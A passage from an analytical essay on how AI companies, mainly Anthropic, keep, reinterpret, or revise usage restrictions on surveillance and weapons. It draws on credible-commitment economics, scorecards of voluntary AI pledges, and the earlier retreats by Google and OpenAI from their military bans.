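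The policy allows exceptions, so none of this broke a promise, and the public rules stayed the same. Exceptions are therefore the hardest of the three powers for outsiders to follow, because someone who compared the June 2024 and November 2026 sentences would conclude that nothing had happened.

The leaders did keep the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare in every version of the Department's policy, and they lost a large customer over them. This is evidence of those particular leaders' resolve, since the two limits had the same status in the policy as the restrictions they were willing to drop. Michael's account of the December 2025 meeting, if accurate, suggests that Anthropic's leaders were open to making exceptions by telephone even to one of these two limits. He was the Department's chief negotiator, and they may have meant something narrower than he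 understood.

### Deciding what a rule covers

Leaders who do not want to grant an exception can sometimes reach the same result by interpreting the rule. In 2023 Anthropic prohibited businesses from using its products for "battlefield management applications", which it listed among the ways of covertly tracking people, and its November 2026 policy still lists battlefield management as prohibited surveillance. Yet in his CBS interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), Amodei named "combat support operations" among the military's uses of Claude.

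Software that shows a commander where enemy soldiers are would seem to be battlefield management in the ordinary sense, and those soldiers have not consented to it. Anthropic may have waived its ban on battlefield management in the Department's contract, or it may take the phrase to mean something narrower than supporting combat. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, although in the first case the company has set a rule aside and in the second it believes it is following the rule.

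The surveillance rule also has exemptions that someone has to interpret. It exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis" unless someone uses it for a prohibited purpose. Suppose an agency has bought location records from millions of phones and asks Claude how crowds move through a city, which is aggregated analysis. If the agency then asks which phones were at a particular protest and where they spend the night, it is tracking people. The two requests may come minutes apart and use the same data, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the first was part of the tracking.

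Some of the interpretation happens outside the policy. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited surveillance by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic describes the examples as "non-exhaustive" and promises more as capabilities evolve. One example is tracking people's online activities or movements "without notification or consent". The policy in force since November requires the person's consent. An employer that tells its staff an agent is tracking them, but doesn't ask for their consent, therefore appears to violate the policy but might not violate the help page.

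Anthropic says that this guidance does not supersede the policy, so consent should be required. But a customer who wants to know what the rule means would naturally look at the examples, which Anthropic can change without issuing a new version of the policy. Anthropic offers to email customers when it updates the usage policy or any of four other legal documents, but not when it updates its help pages.

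Interpretation can also make a rule stricter, and government customers have objected to this. Gizmodo reports that an administration official complained to the news site Semafor that Anthropic's policy makes a moral judgment. The official had a point, since the policy uses the word "impairs", and deciding whether a police tool impairs civil liberties is partly a moral question. But if Anthropic let each police force interpret the word, the rule would hardly restrict them.

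### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Revision is the most visible of the three powers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of Anthropic's usage policy since September 2023. The last two took effect on 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026, and Anthropic published each about a month beforehand. The current page links to the previous version, so readers can compare the texts, at least those that apply to ordinary customers.

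| | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons | No producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons; names high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Adds testing, targeting software and arming drones; bans illegal sales and transfers |
| Surveillance | No tracking of location, emotional state or communications without consent; no police use outside a short list | Reworded, with no change in substance according to Anthropic | Covers online activities, associations and data already collected; bans specified police uses and any that impair civil liberties |
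| Campaign targeting | No campaigning or lobbying at all | Campaigning allowed unless deceptive or disruptive; no personalised targeting | Ban on personalised targeting removed; longer rules on deception |

The weapons rules mostly became stricter. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, a record of the clause as it stood in March 2026, preserves the 2025 wording, which named the weapons that could kill the most people. The 2026 version also covers software and components for operating a weapon. It replaces "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" with "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", so it covers a drone built to destroy an empty radar station.

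The rules loosened in one respect. The 2024 policy prohibited customers from marketing or distributing weapons, and the 2025 clause dropped both words. The current version forbids only illegal sales and transfers, so a licensed gun dealer who asked Claude to write an advertisement would have broken the rule in 2024 but probably would not now. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the August post that summarised "some of the changes", did not mention weapons, so it left out both this loosening and the stricter rules that came with it.

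The largest change on surveillance favours the people governments might watch. The 2026 rule expressly covers "analysis of previously collected data", the practice Amodei had warned about in February, and prohibits customers from improving tools for such surveillance. InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists both among the rules introduced that October. For ordinary customers, Anthropic's rule now covered the gap that the company had accused Congress of leaving in the law.

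Other surveillance rules have loosened since 2024, when Anthropic prohibited every official police use except back-office work, searches for missing persons and related applications. In August 2025 it removed the list of exceptions because users found it confusing, and said that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". The current policy prohibits specified police uses, such as suggesting whom to investigate or arrest, along with any application that impairs civil liberties. An unforeseen police use, which the 2024 policy would have forbidden by default, is now allowed unless a prohibition covers it. The broadest prohibition depends on Anthropic's view of civil liberties.

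Two smaller edits also loosened Anthropic's rules. In 2024 the company prohibited any scoring of people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour. The current rule applies to scoring done "without notification or their consent", which could be read to permit a scheme that people know about but never agreed to. Anthropic also used to prohibit systems that infer people's emotions, and now makes an exception for "medical or safety reasons". A government that wanted to scan crowds for anger could claim that exception by describing its purpose as safety.

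Campaign targeting is the clearest example of how a company can loosen a limit. In August 2025 Anthropic explained that it had banned campaign content because nobody knew how AI-generated material would affect democratic processes, and added that "these are still prominent risks". It narrowed the ban anyway because users had said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*, a news report from that month, described this as loosening the policy, while Anthropic said it was "tailoring" its restrictions. Anthropic chose to revise the ban even though its stated reason for the ban still held.

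Anthropic kept one firm limit in 2025, on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Fourteen months later, it had removed that limit too. According to InternetUA, Anthropic lifted the blanket ban to allow legitimate civic projects, such as translating voter instructions into other languages. Translations are sensible to allow, but an exception for them would have been enough. Instead, a campaign may now use Claude to tailor messages to individual voters using data about them, if it stays honest and follows the policy's other rules.

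Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes "are intended to clarify existing rules". That fairly describes the new section on deceptive campaigns, which gathers prohibitions previously scattered across the policy, but not the end of the targeting ban, which Anthropic disclosed in the same post. Another change affects every rule in the policy. As Rijo points out, Anthropic used to say that it might act if it "learned" of a violation, and it now may do so if it "suspects" one. This gives the company more freedom to enforce its rules without adding any obligation to do so.

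Leaders can also change the reason for a rule without changing the rule. Amodei told CBS that domestic mass surveillance was wrong even where it was legal. The District Court records that Anthropic had also argued, in its earlier exchanges with the Department, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A better model could remove the second objection. If Anthropic's leaders ever wanted to allow some kind of domestic analysis, they could cite that improvement and their own argument from 2026.

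### Whether discretion is justified

Some of these changes were improvements, which is a good argument for letting leaders make them. If Anthropic had been unable to rewrite its 2024 policy, the public rules would still not mention armed drones or the analysis of purchased data. The old campaign rule, read literally, prohibited charities from using Claude to draft letters to legislators.

Exceptions can be just as sensible. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to allow uses that suited the agency's mission. Rules that keep the public away from dangerous biology can easily obstruct the people whose job is to stop outbreaks, and a company with no power to make exceptions would have to leave those obstacles in place.

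Amodei defends leadership discretion by appealing to Anthropic's knowledge of AI. He told CBS that for now Anthropic's people were "the ones who see this technology on the front line". When the interviewer objected that Boeing doesn't tell the military what to do with its aircraft, he answered that aircraft have been around long enough for a general to understand fairly well how they work. He said AI was changing too fast for that, because the computation that goes into the models was doubling every four months.

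Anthropic's claim to understand Claude better than the Department does is a reasonable basis for its authority in 2026, but a temporary one. Officers will get used to AI, and the government will build up its own experts and tests. The Department could then say that it understands Claude as well as it understands a fighter jet, and Anthropic's claim would weaken even if its concerns were still sound.

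The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. Amodei said that nobody on the ground had run into the two limits "to our knowledge", but a company that cannot see the prompts may not know when someone has. Expertise in AI doesn't settle the moral part of a rule either. Anthropic's engineers may be the best judges of whether Claude can identify a tank, but they have no special standing to decide whether campaigns should target voters individually, or how much a police force may infer from someone's associations.

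The main objection to discretion is that it requires outsiders to trust particular people. Those people can leave, or change their minds in good faith, as they did about campaign targeting within 14 months. The policy refers to "Anthropic's judgment", not Amodei's, so whoever runs the company in ten years will be able to waive its restrictions, even if they don't share the convictions of the people who wrote them. Who runs it then will depend on voting control and on the company's trustees.

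Discretion also makes a limit harder to defend in a negotiation. A customer who knows that a company's leaders can waive a rule has good reason to keep pressing them after they refuse. If the leaders had no power to waive it, they could tell the customer that.

Much of the case for discretion would still hold if Anthropic used it more openly. The company needs to be able to adapt its rules, but that doesn't justify loosening them privately for one customer. The need to keep particular operations secret is a legitimate reason to withhold their details, but a weak reason to withhold the categories of permitted use. Anthropic had already published one category, foreign intelligence analysis, and the court later disclosed another, offensive cyber operations, in a public order.

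The CBS interviewer asked Amodei "why should Americans trust you", the head of a private company, to make these decisions instead of the federal government. He replied that a private company can choose what to sell, and that a government that dislikes the terms can use another contractor. This is a good defence of Anthropic's right to refuse, but it gives Americans no reason to expect that the company will keep refusing, because a company that can choose what to sell can also change its mind.

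Amodei was next asked whether Anthropic knew better than the Pentagon, and said "We don't". He called the standoff "not tenable in the long term" and said Congress should set the rules, but that in the meantime the company had to "draw a line in the sand". He therefore defended private discretion as a stopgap, but did not say what would happen to Anthropic's limits if Congress never acted.

Later in the interview he did promise to hold it, saying "We're not going to move on those red lines." That promise is firmer than anything in the usage policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy eight months later and could have ruled out government exceptions to the two limits. But the version that took effect in November 2026 does not single out fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and its sentence on government customers is the same as in 2024.

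## Incentives to keep or drop a promise, and how often companies keep them

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is good evidence of what its leaders were willing to give up at the time, but weaker evidence of what the company would do later if the contract were bigger, other people were in charge and the public had lost interest. Economists call a promise a credible commitment if others have good reason to believe it because whoever made it could not break it or would be worse off for doing so. They have studied how to make promises credible since the 1970s, mostly those of governments and central banks, and much of what they found applies to a company that can rewrite its own rules.

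### Why a good plan can stop being worth keeping

Promises can fail even when everyone involved is honest. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that wants only what is best for society and knows exactly how its policies work. They showed that it will usually do worse by choosing the best policy afresh each year than by following a rule. People act now on what they expect the government to do later, and once they have acted, the government no longer has the same reason to do what they expected.

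Patents are one of their examples. An inventor spends money on a new product because a patent will keep competitors away. Once the invention exists, society would gain if everyone could copy it, so a government that considered only the present would refuse the patent. Inventors would expect this and invent less. Another example is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody lived. It could announce that it won't pay for flood defences, but people know the government will protect houses once they are there, so they build anyway, and the army's engineers later put up dams.

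A two-period version shows exactly where the two ways of choosing differ. Let *S* be society's welfare, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be what people do in the first and second periods. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the functions that describe how those choices respond to policy, and π₂ is the policy the government carries out in the second period. A government that plans everything at the start allows for the effect of π₂ on *x*₁, because people look ahead. A government that decides again in the second period treats *x*₁ as settled, and so leaves this term out of its calculation:

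(∂*X*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The part before the square brackets measures how much people's early choices depend on the policy they expect. The part inside measures how much those choices affect welfare, both directly and through what people do next. Deciding afresh gives the best result only if one of the two is zero, either because nobody relies on the promise or because the choices it influences make no difference to welfare.

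People rely on usage restrictions. An engineer may join Anthropic because it refuses certain work, a customer may choose Claude for the same reason, and a legislator may decide that a law can wait. Suppose the government then offers the company a large contract if it drops the limit. The company already has the engineer and the customer, so keeping its promise now mostly means losing revenue. If the engineer and the customer had foreseen this, they would have given the promise less weight from the beginning. A company that wants their trust therefore has a selfish reason to want to be bound by its promise.

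A government customer that expects an AI company to eventually drop a restriction can build its systems around the model as if the restriction didn't exist. It can then truthfully argue that its operations depend on the model and that the restriction endangers them.

The analogy is imperfect because Kydland and Prescott's government shares the public's goals, and a company only partly does. Dropping a limit could be good for Anthropic and bad for the people under surveillance, an ordinary conflict of interest that would exist even if nobody had relied on the limit. But Kydland and Prescott's argument is still a reason to doubt that good leaders are enough protection. They opposed discretion because it means choosing whatever is best in the current situation, not because they thought policymakers were "stupid or evil".

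Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and suggested making the rules slow to change. For example, Congress could pass rules for taxes and the money supply that would take effect only two years later. If Anthropic had needed two years to loosen either limit, Amodei could have told Hegseth on 24 February that nobody at the company had the power to agree by the 27th. But a two-year delay would be very awkward in a field where models change every few months, and even Kydland and Prescott made an exception for emergencies.

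### Rules that someone can override at a cost

An exception for emergencies can defeat a rule, since anyone who wants to break the rule will say there is an emergency. In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann modelled a way around this for central banks, whose underlying problem Kydland and Prescott had already described. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that is free to reset its policy is tempted to create unexpected inflation, but people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs.

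In Lohmann's model, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This keeps inflation low, but the banker reacts too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would do the government political damage. In ordinary times that damage would outweigh any gain, so the strict policy stands. In an extreme shock the government would otherwise dismiss the banker, so the banker gives way just enough to prevent it. Lohmann (2003) points out in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the government in this model never actually dismisses anyone, even though the banker's policy changes.

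A provision like this is an escape clause, which allows a departure from the rule in specified circumstances, ideally with a penalty. With no penalty, the government would have full discretion, and with an infinite one, the rule would hold even when keeping it was a disaster. Anthropic's sentence on government customers is close to having no penalty, since nothing in the policy penalizes an exception. A stricter version might require the company to announce the category of use it was allowing, let the exception lapse after a year, and give away the profit from it. Giving up the profit would be particularly useful because the penalty would grow with the temptation.

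A central bank's escape clause works partly because outsiders can see the emergency. The UK Treasury can instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited period in extreme economic circumstances, and anyone can look up the unemployment figures. When an army asks an AI company for an exception to a weapons limit, the army may also be the main source of evidence that the exception is necessary. Lohmann's result also assumes that the government can choose the right banker and set the right penalty for overruling them. No one can do this for an AI company, except perhaps its founders when they write its constitution.

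Her model also suggests that counting a company's formal exceptions may not show whether it has kept its limits. No central banker is dismissed in the model, so someone who counted dismissals might wrongly conclude that the rule had never given way. An AI company's leaders could likewise avoid an open exception by reading the restriction a little more loosely each time a powerful customer complained.

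In her 2003 essay, Lohmann argues that an audience deters people from breaking a commitment when it can notice the breach and punish it. A couple who talk about marriage in a restaurant can later disagree about what they promised, which is harder after vows in front of their relatives. The type of audience also matters. Voters can remove a government, but millions of them cannot follow the details that might excuse a broken promise. Experts, who can follow those details, have less power. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, set a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Its reputation survived because the specialists who watched the target understood its explanations.

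For a usage restriction to hold, people outside the company must be able to tell whether it has expired or the company has changed it. Researchers who test models could probably tell the difference if they had the company's results and knew what standard it had set. The public can hurt a company by cancelling subscriptions, but most people will know only the headline.

### A model of when a promise holds

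A simple model shows how much depends on the audience. Suppose a company cares only about money and is deciding whether to drop a usage restriction. It keeps its promise if

*G* < *q* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

where

- *G* is the one-off gain from dropping the restriction, such as the profit on a contract;
- *L* is the yearly loss if observers see a breach, because some customers leave or trust the company less;
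- *d* is the discount factor, meaning what a dollar next year is worth to the company today;
- *q* is the chance that observers see a breach, and do not take the change for a legitimate expiry.

The fraction comes from adding up the losses over time. A loss of *L* next year is worth *dL* today, the same loss a year later is worth *d*²*L*, and so on without end. The sum *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … equals *d*/(1 − *d*).

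Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is $50 million, *d* is 0.9 and *G* is $200 million. Then *d*/(1 − *d*) is 9, so a breach that everyone recognised would cost the company $450 million in today's money. If *q* is 0.8, the expected loss is $360 million, which is more than the gain, so the company keeps its promise. If *q* is 0.2, the expected loss is only $90 million, so it breaks the promise. The company is equally selfish and the contract is the same in both cases. With these figures, the company keeps its promise whenever *q* is above about 0.44.

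| Case (invented figures) | Expected loss | Gain | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.8 | $360 million | $200 million | holds |
| *q* = 0.2 | $90 million | $200 million | falls |
| *q* = 0.8, less patient company (*d* = 0.7) | $93 million | $200 million | falls |
| *q* = 0.8, customers forgive after three years | $98 million | $200 million | falls |
| *q* = 0.8, larger contract | $360 million | $500 million | falls |

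A company that is short of cash, or whose chief executive expects to leave soon, will have a low *d*. The assumption that customers never forgive a breach favors keeping the promise. If they do forgive, even a very visible breach may be profitable. In the last case, a breach would be profitable however visible it was, because the gain is larger than the full $450 million.

*q* depends on both whether the change comes to light and whether the people who learn of it judge it a breach. A secret exception does not meet the first requirement. If a company dropped a restriction in a press release, everybody would know, but *q* would still be only 0.2 if four in five observers accepted that the stated condition had changed.

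This is why reputation protects Anthropic's limit on surveillance better than its limit on weapons. Anthropic bases the surveillance limit on principle, so it would struggle to present an open reversal as the limit expiring. The weapons limit depends on reliability but sets no threshold, so the company could drop it by saying the technology had become reliable enough. The surveillance limit is more exposed to quiet reinterpretation, which may never become public.

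A company can raise *q* by publishing a threshold in advance or by reporting its exceptions. Either step is a reasonable test of the company's intentions, because it has little downside if the company intends to keep its word and a large one if it doesn't. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the general method, which scholars of international relations call tying hands. Someone who ties their hands stands to lose more if they break a promise later, but loses nothing if they keep it. A government does this when it makes a pledge in public, where voters and other countries can hold it to account.

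Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but two of the obstacles they identify also affect companies. First, power shifts, so a penalty that looks large today may be trivial compared with what a country could gain once it has the technology. Similarly, *G* may grow much faster than *L* as military AI becomes more valuable. Second, the people in charge change or come to want different things, so even an accurate signal of their intentions can go out of date. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited. A company that dropped its weapons limit in the name of national defence might meet the same tolerance, which would make *L* small.

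In the model, a company is also punished only when observers think it has broken its promise. If customers were suspicious enough to punish every change, even when a limit ended because its stated condition had been met, a company that waited until its models were reliable would suffer as much as one that didn't, so it would have less reason to wait. Companies that mean what they say about conditions should want critics who can tell an honest expiry from a breach, even though those critics would be harder on them in other cases.

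The model leaves out sincere values, staff departures and penalties for keeping the promise. Adding them gives

*G* + *P* < *q* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*) + *V* + *E*

where *V* is what the leaders would pay to act on their convictions, *E* is the cost of losing employees who object, and *P* is any penalty for keeping the promise. Employees can often see what outsiders can't, so *E* does not depend on *q* in the same way, and a disgruntled engineer who talks to a journalist raises *q* as well. Penalties work in the other direction. If a government threatened to impose $300 million of losses on the company for holding out, the left side would rise to $500 million, and a promise that had been safe at *q* = 0.8 would fall unless *V* and *E* together came to more than $140 million. The supply chain risk designation was a penalty of this sort.

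Anthropic's refusal in February suggests that *V* was large, but whether a promise survives also depends on circumstances. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* makes this point with a model of a government that holds its exchange rate fixed in good times and devalues if unemployment gets too high. Even a "tough" policymaker may give in when circumstances are bad enough. If every year of holding out also left a company poorer, its past firmness would still be good evidence of its character, but weak evidence that it could afford to hold out again.

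### What scorecards of AI companies' promises measure

Nobody has measured *q* or *L* for a usage restriction. The closest evidence concerns other voluntary promises by AI companies, and the most detailed study looked at eight promises that the White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so these promises also had a stated condition.

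Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company got a point if its own public documents through 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13.3%. Palantir, the contractor through which much of the US military used Claude, scored 36.7%.

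The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results text also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes can't produce an average that high.)

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish what they did, so a zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing. Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable property, so it has strong commercial reasons to guard them and some reason not to describe how it does so. The 17% therefore probably reflects nondisclosure more than negligence. The scoring could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even where other behaviour conflicted with them, and companies that make no images or audio automatically passed most of the tests on labelling such content.

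The results for individual indicators are more informative than the average. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also how it sells them. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which brings in no money. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. This is roughly what the incentive model would predict, since it expects companies to keep easy promises and neglect unprofitable ones. The scores can't show that the companies acted because of the promise, and the companies might have done most of what earned them points without it.

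The study also indirectly suggests how hard it is to recognise a breach. Two researchers independently scored every company using the same criteria and evidence, and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, almost a quarter. They attributed this partly to vague wording, such as a promise to work on "protecting children". Customers are unlikely to agree to punish a company if two careful readers can't agree whether it kept its word. Wang and colleagues recommend two changes that would each raise *q*: specifying in future commitments what would count as fulfilling them, and requiring companies to report publicly on what they did, for instance after six months.

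Companies sometimes fail to keep even clear promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and anyone can check online whether a company has done so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not, including all three Chinese companies the paper names among the signatories. Their failure was almost certain to be noticed, so they presumably expected to lose little by it. Some of them were not building the most advanced models and may have thought that nobody was waiting for their framework.

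Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded more than 100 pages of company frameworks at face value, and warns that this can overrate companies that make detailed promises but don't keep them well. It cites xAI, which had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests. Public grading might even encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds a deeper weakness, which is that the companies themselves define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results.

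The newest scorecard, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies and comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI on 2.28 and Google DeepMind on 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Citing the same index, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. The index's reviewers also flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk of harm.

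A grade in this index combines expert opinions on many things, from a company's tests to its governance, and isn't a count of promises kept. A company could lose marks for breaking a promise or for never having made one. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, so even a change in rank needs careful interpretation. Anthropic's first place is a reason to trust it more than its rivals on safety in general. But it is little evidence of whether Anthropic will keep the two limits, because a company can test its models thoroughly and still sell them for surveillance.

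### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

Unlike these scorecards, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, followed a large group of promises to their deadline and then checked what happened to the companies that failed. The researchers identified 1,041 firms that had set a target for cutting emissions by 2020 and looked for the results, mainly in reports to CDP, the central source for such disclosures. They also searched two news databases and the failed firms' sustainability reports.

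| What became of the 2020 target | Firms | Share | Publicity the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 12 press releases and 14 news articles |
| Missed | 88 | 8% | no press releases; news coverage of 3 firms |
| No outcome reported | 320 | 31% | none |

Companies stopped mentioning nearly four times as many targets as they openly missed. For example, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its old target in its financial statements for 2020 but had set new ones for 2025 and 2045. Some of the 320 firms that stopped mentioning their targets may have met them, so the true failure rate is between 8%, if all of them did, and 39%, if none did. The pandemic also cut travel and production in 2020, so some of the successes may have been due more to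 lockdowns than to the companies' efforts.

Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missing" the target. The press covered three of the failures, all at firms that had admitted them, which suggests that journalists were relying on companies to report their own broken promises.

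Failure to keep the promise led to no significant change in share prices, trading volumes, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals on the environment. The original announcements, however, had brought significant improvements in media sentiment and environmental scores, according to the version of Lu (2025) published in *Nature Climate Change*. In the model's terms, the firms gained the benefit when they made the promise, and their expected loss from later failing to keep it was close to zero. With only 88 failures and share prices that move for many reasons, the study could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a penalty big enough to discipline companies.

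This is discouraging for anyone who relies on reputation to enforce a promise, but emissions targets are only partly comparable to usage restrictions. A firm can miss an emissions target through bad luck or a supplier's failure, whereas dropping a restriction is a decision, which people tend to judge more harshly. Far more people also heard about Anthropic's two limits in 2026 than ever heard of a typical firm's emissions target, and the press would report it right away if the company openly abandoned one of them. The study also did not count employees who resigned or customers who left, and resignations could be the most damaging consequence for an AI company competing for a small number of researchers.

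In other respects a usage restriction is easier to abandon than an emissions target. The emissions targets had a number and a date, yet a third of the outcomes went unreported. Anthropic's weapons limit has neither, so no one is due to check it in any given year. The comparison also fits the less well-known parts of a usage policy much better than the two red lines. Few people, for example, would have noticed the end of the ban on personalised campaign targeting if Anthropic hadn't announced it.

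Lu and colleagues could at least tell that a target had disappeared, because they had a record of the original promise and could look for its result. A private exception to a usage restriction leaves no missing result for a researcher to notice.

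## What happened to earlier restrictions on weapons and surveillance

Google refused work on weapons or surveillance in 2018, before Anthropic did. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Axon, the dominant American supplier of police body cameras, have each had a limit too. Most of these limits have since ended, narrowed or been tested.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's pledge began as a concession to its staff. The company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google did not renew the contract, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement from the American privacy group EPIC.

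That June, Google published a set of AI principles with a list of applications it would not "design or deploy". The list included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It did not ban all military work, and Google said in the same post that it would keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, healthcare, and search and rescue.

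Google stated no conditions under which it would drop the list, such as better technology, new laws or a change in what other companies did. It called the principles "concrete standards" and said it would take a long-term view "even if it means making short-term tradeoffs". But it also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", which left it free to change anything.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed the deletion from screenshots of the earlier page. The section had still been online the week before, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025). Google published a blog post that day by Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president,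 but the post did not mention the 2018 promises (Fortune, 2025).

Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons for new principles. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025), and that there was now a "global competition" for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). As in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the word "appropriate" lets whoever applies the rule decide how much human control to require.

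This was a revision, since nothing Google had named as a condition in 2018 had changed. The argument about democracies is serious, and a company could sincerely come to believe it. But competition with China was already apparent in 2018, because the Chinese government had announced the year before that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commercial and political setting, however, had clearly changed. Five months after the deletion, Google received one of the Pentagon's four AI awards, and in December 2025 its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil.

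Google's principle lasted less than seven years, and the company needed nobody's consent to replace it. This weakens the idea that a principle is the safest basis for a limit, even though a test result can't invalidate a principle.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" use

OpenAI's original rule was broader than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Read literally, the policy ruled out any work for an army, including administrative work such as payroll.

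OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses when it rewrote its whole usage policy page. It did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and kept "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm.

OpenAI first explained the change by saying that it wanted the policy to be "clearer" and "more readable", with principles that ordinary users could remember. Soon afterwards, Niko Felix, a spokesperson, wrote that the company also wanted to pursue some national security work and was planning cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement that Verdict quotes, the company said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects.

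The second explanation is reasonable. Securing the open-source software that power stations and hospitals run on harms nobody, and the old policy, read literally, might have barred OpenAI from doing it with DARPA. But OpenAI could have solved that problem by adding a sentence that permitted defensive cybersecurity. It deleted the phrase instead, which also opened the way to every other kind of military work that didn't count as developing or using weapons. Felix declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

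Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording could let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as nobody called the work weapons development. She said it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it. Khlaaf, who then worked at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that the old policy disallowed military work, whereas the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law".

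Her description also fits OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon, in which the law and the Department's own policy set the limit on autonomous weapons. Under the wording it used before the 2024 edit, OpenAI could not have signed that contract without openly breaking its own rule, though the edit didn't make the contract inevitable.

It is less certain how much the old ban restrained anyone. In 2023, The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and the company would not say. By January 2024, custom versions of ChatGPT on OpenAI's site suggested that American military staff were already using it for paperwork.

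### Meta's exception for American defence

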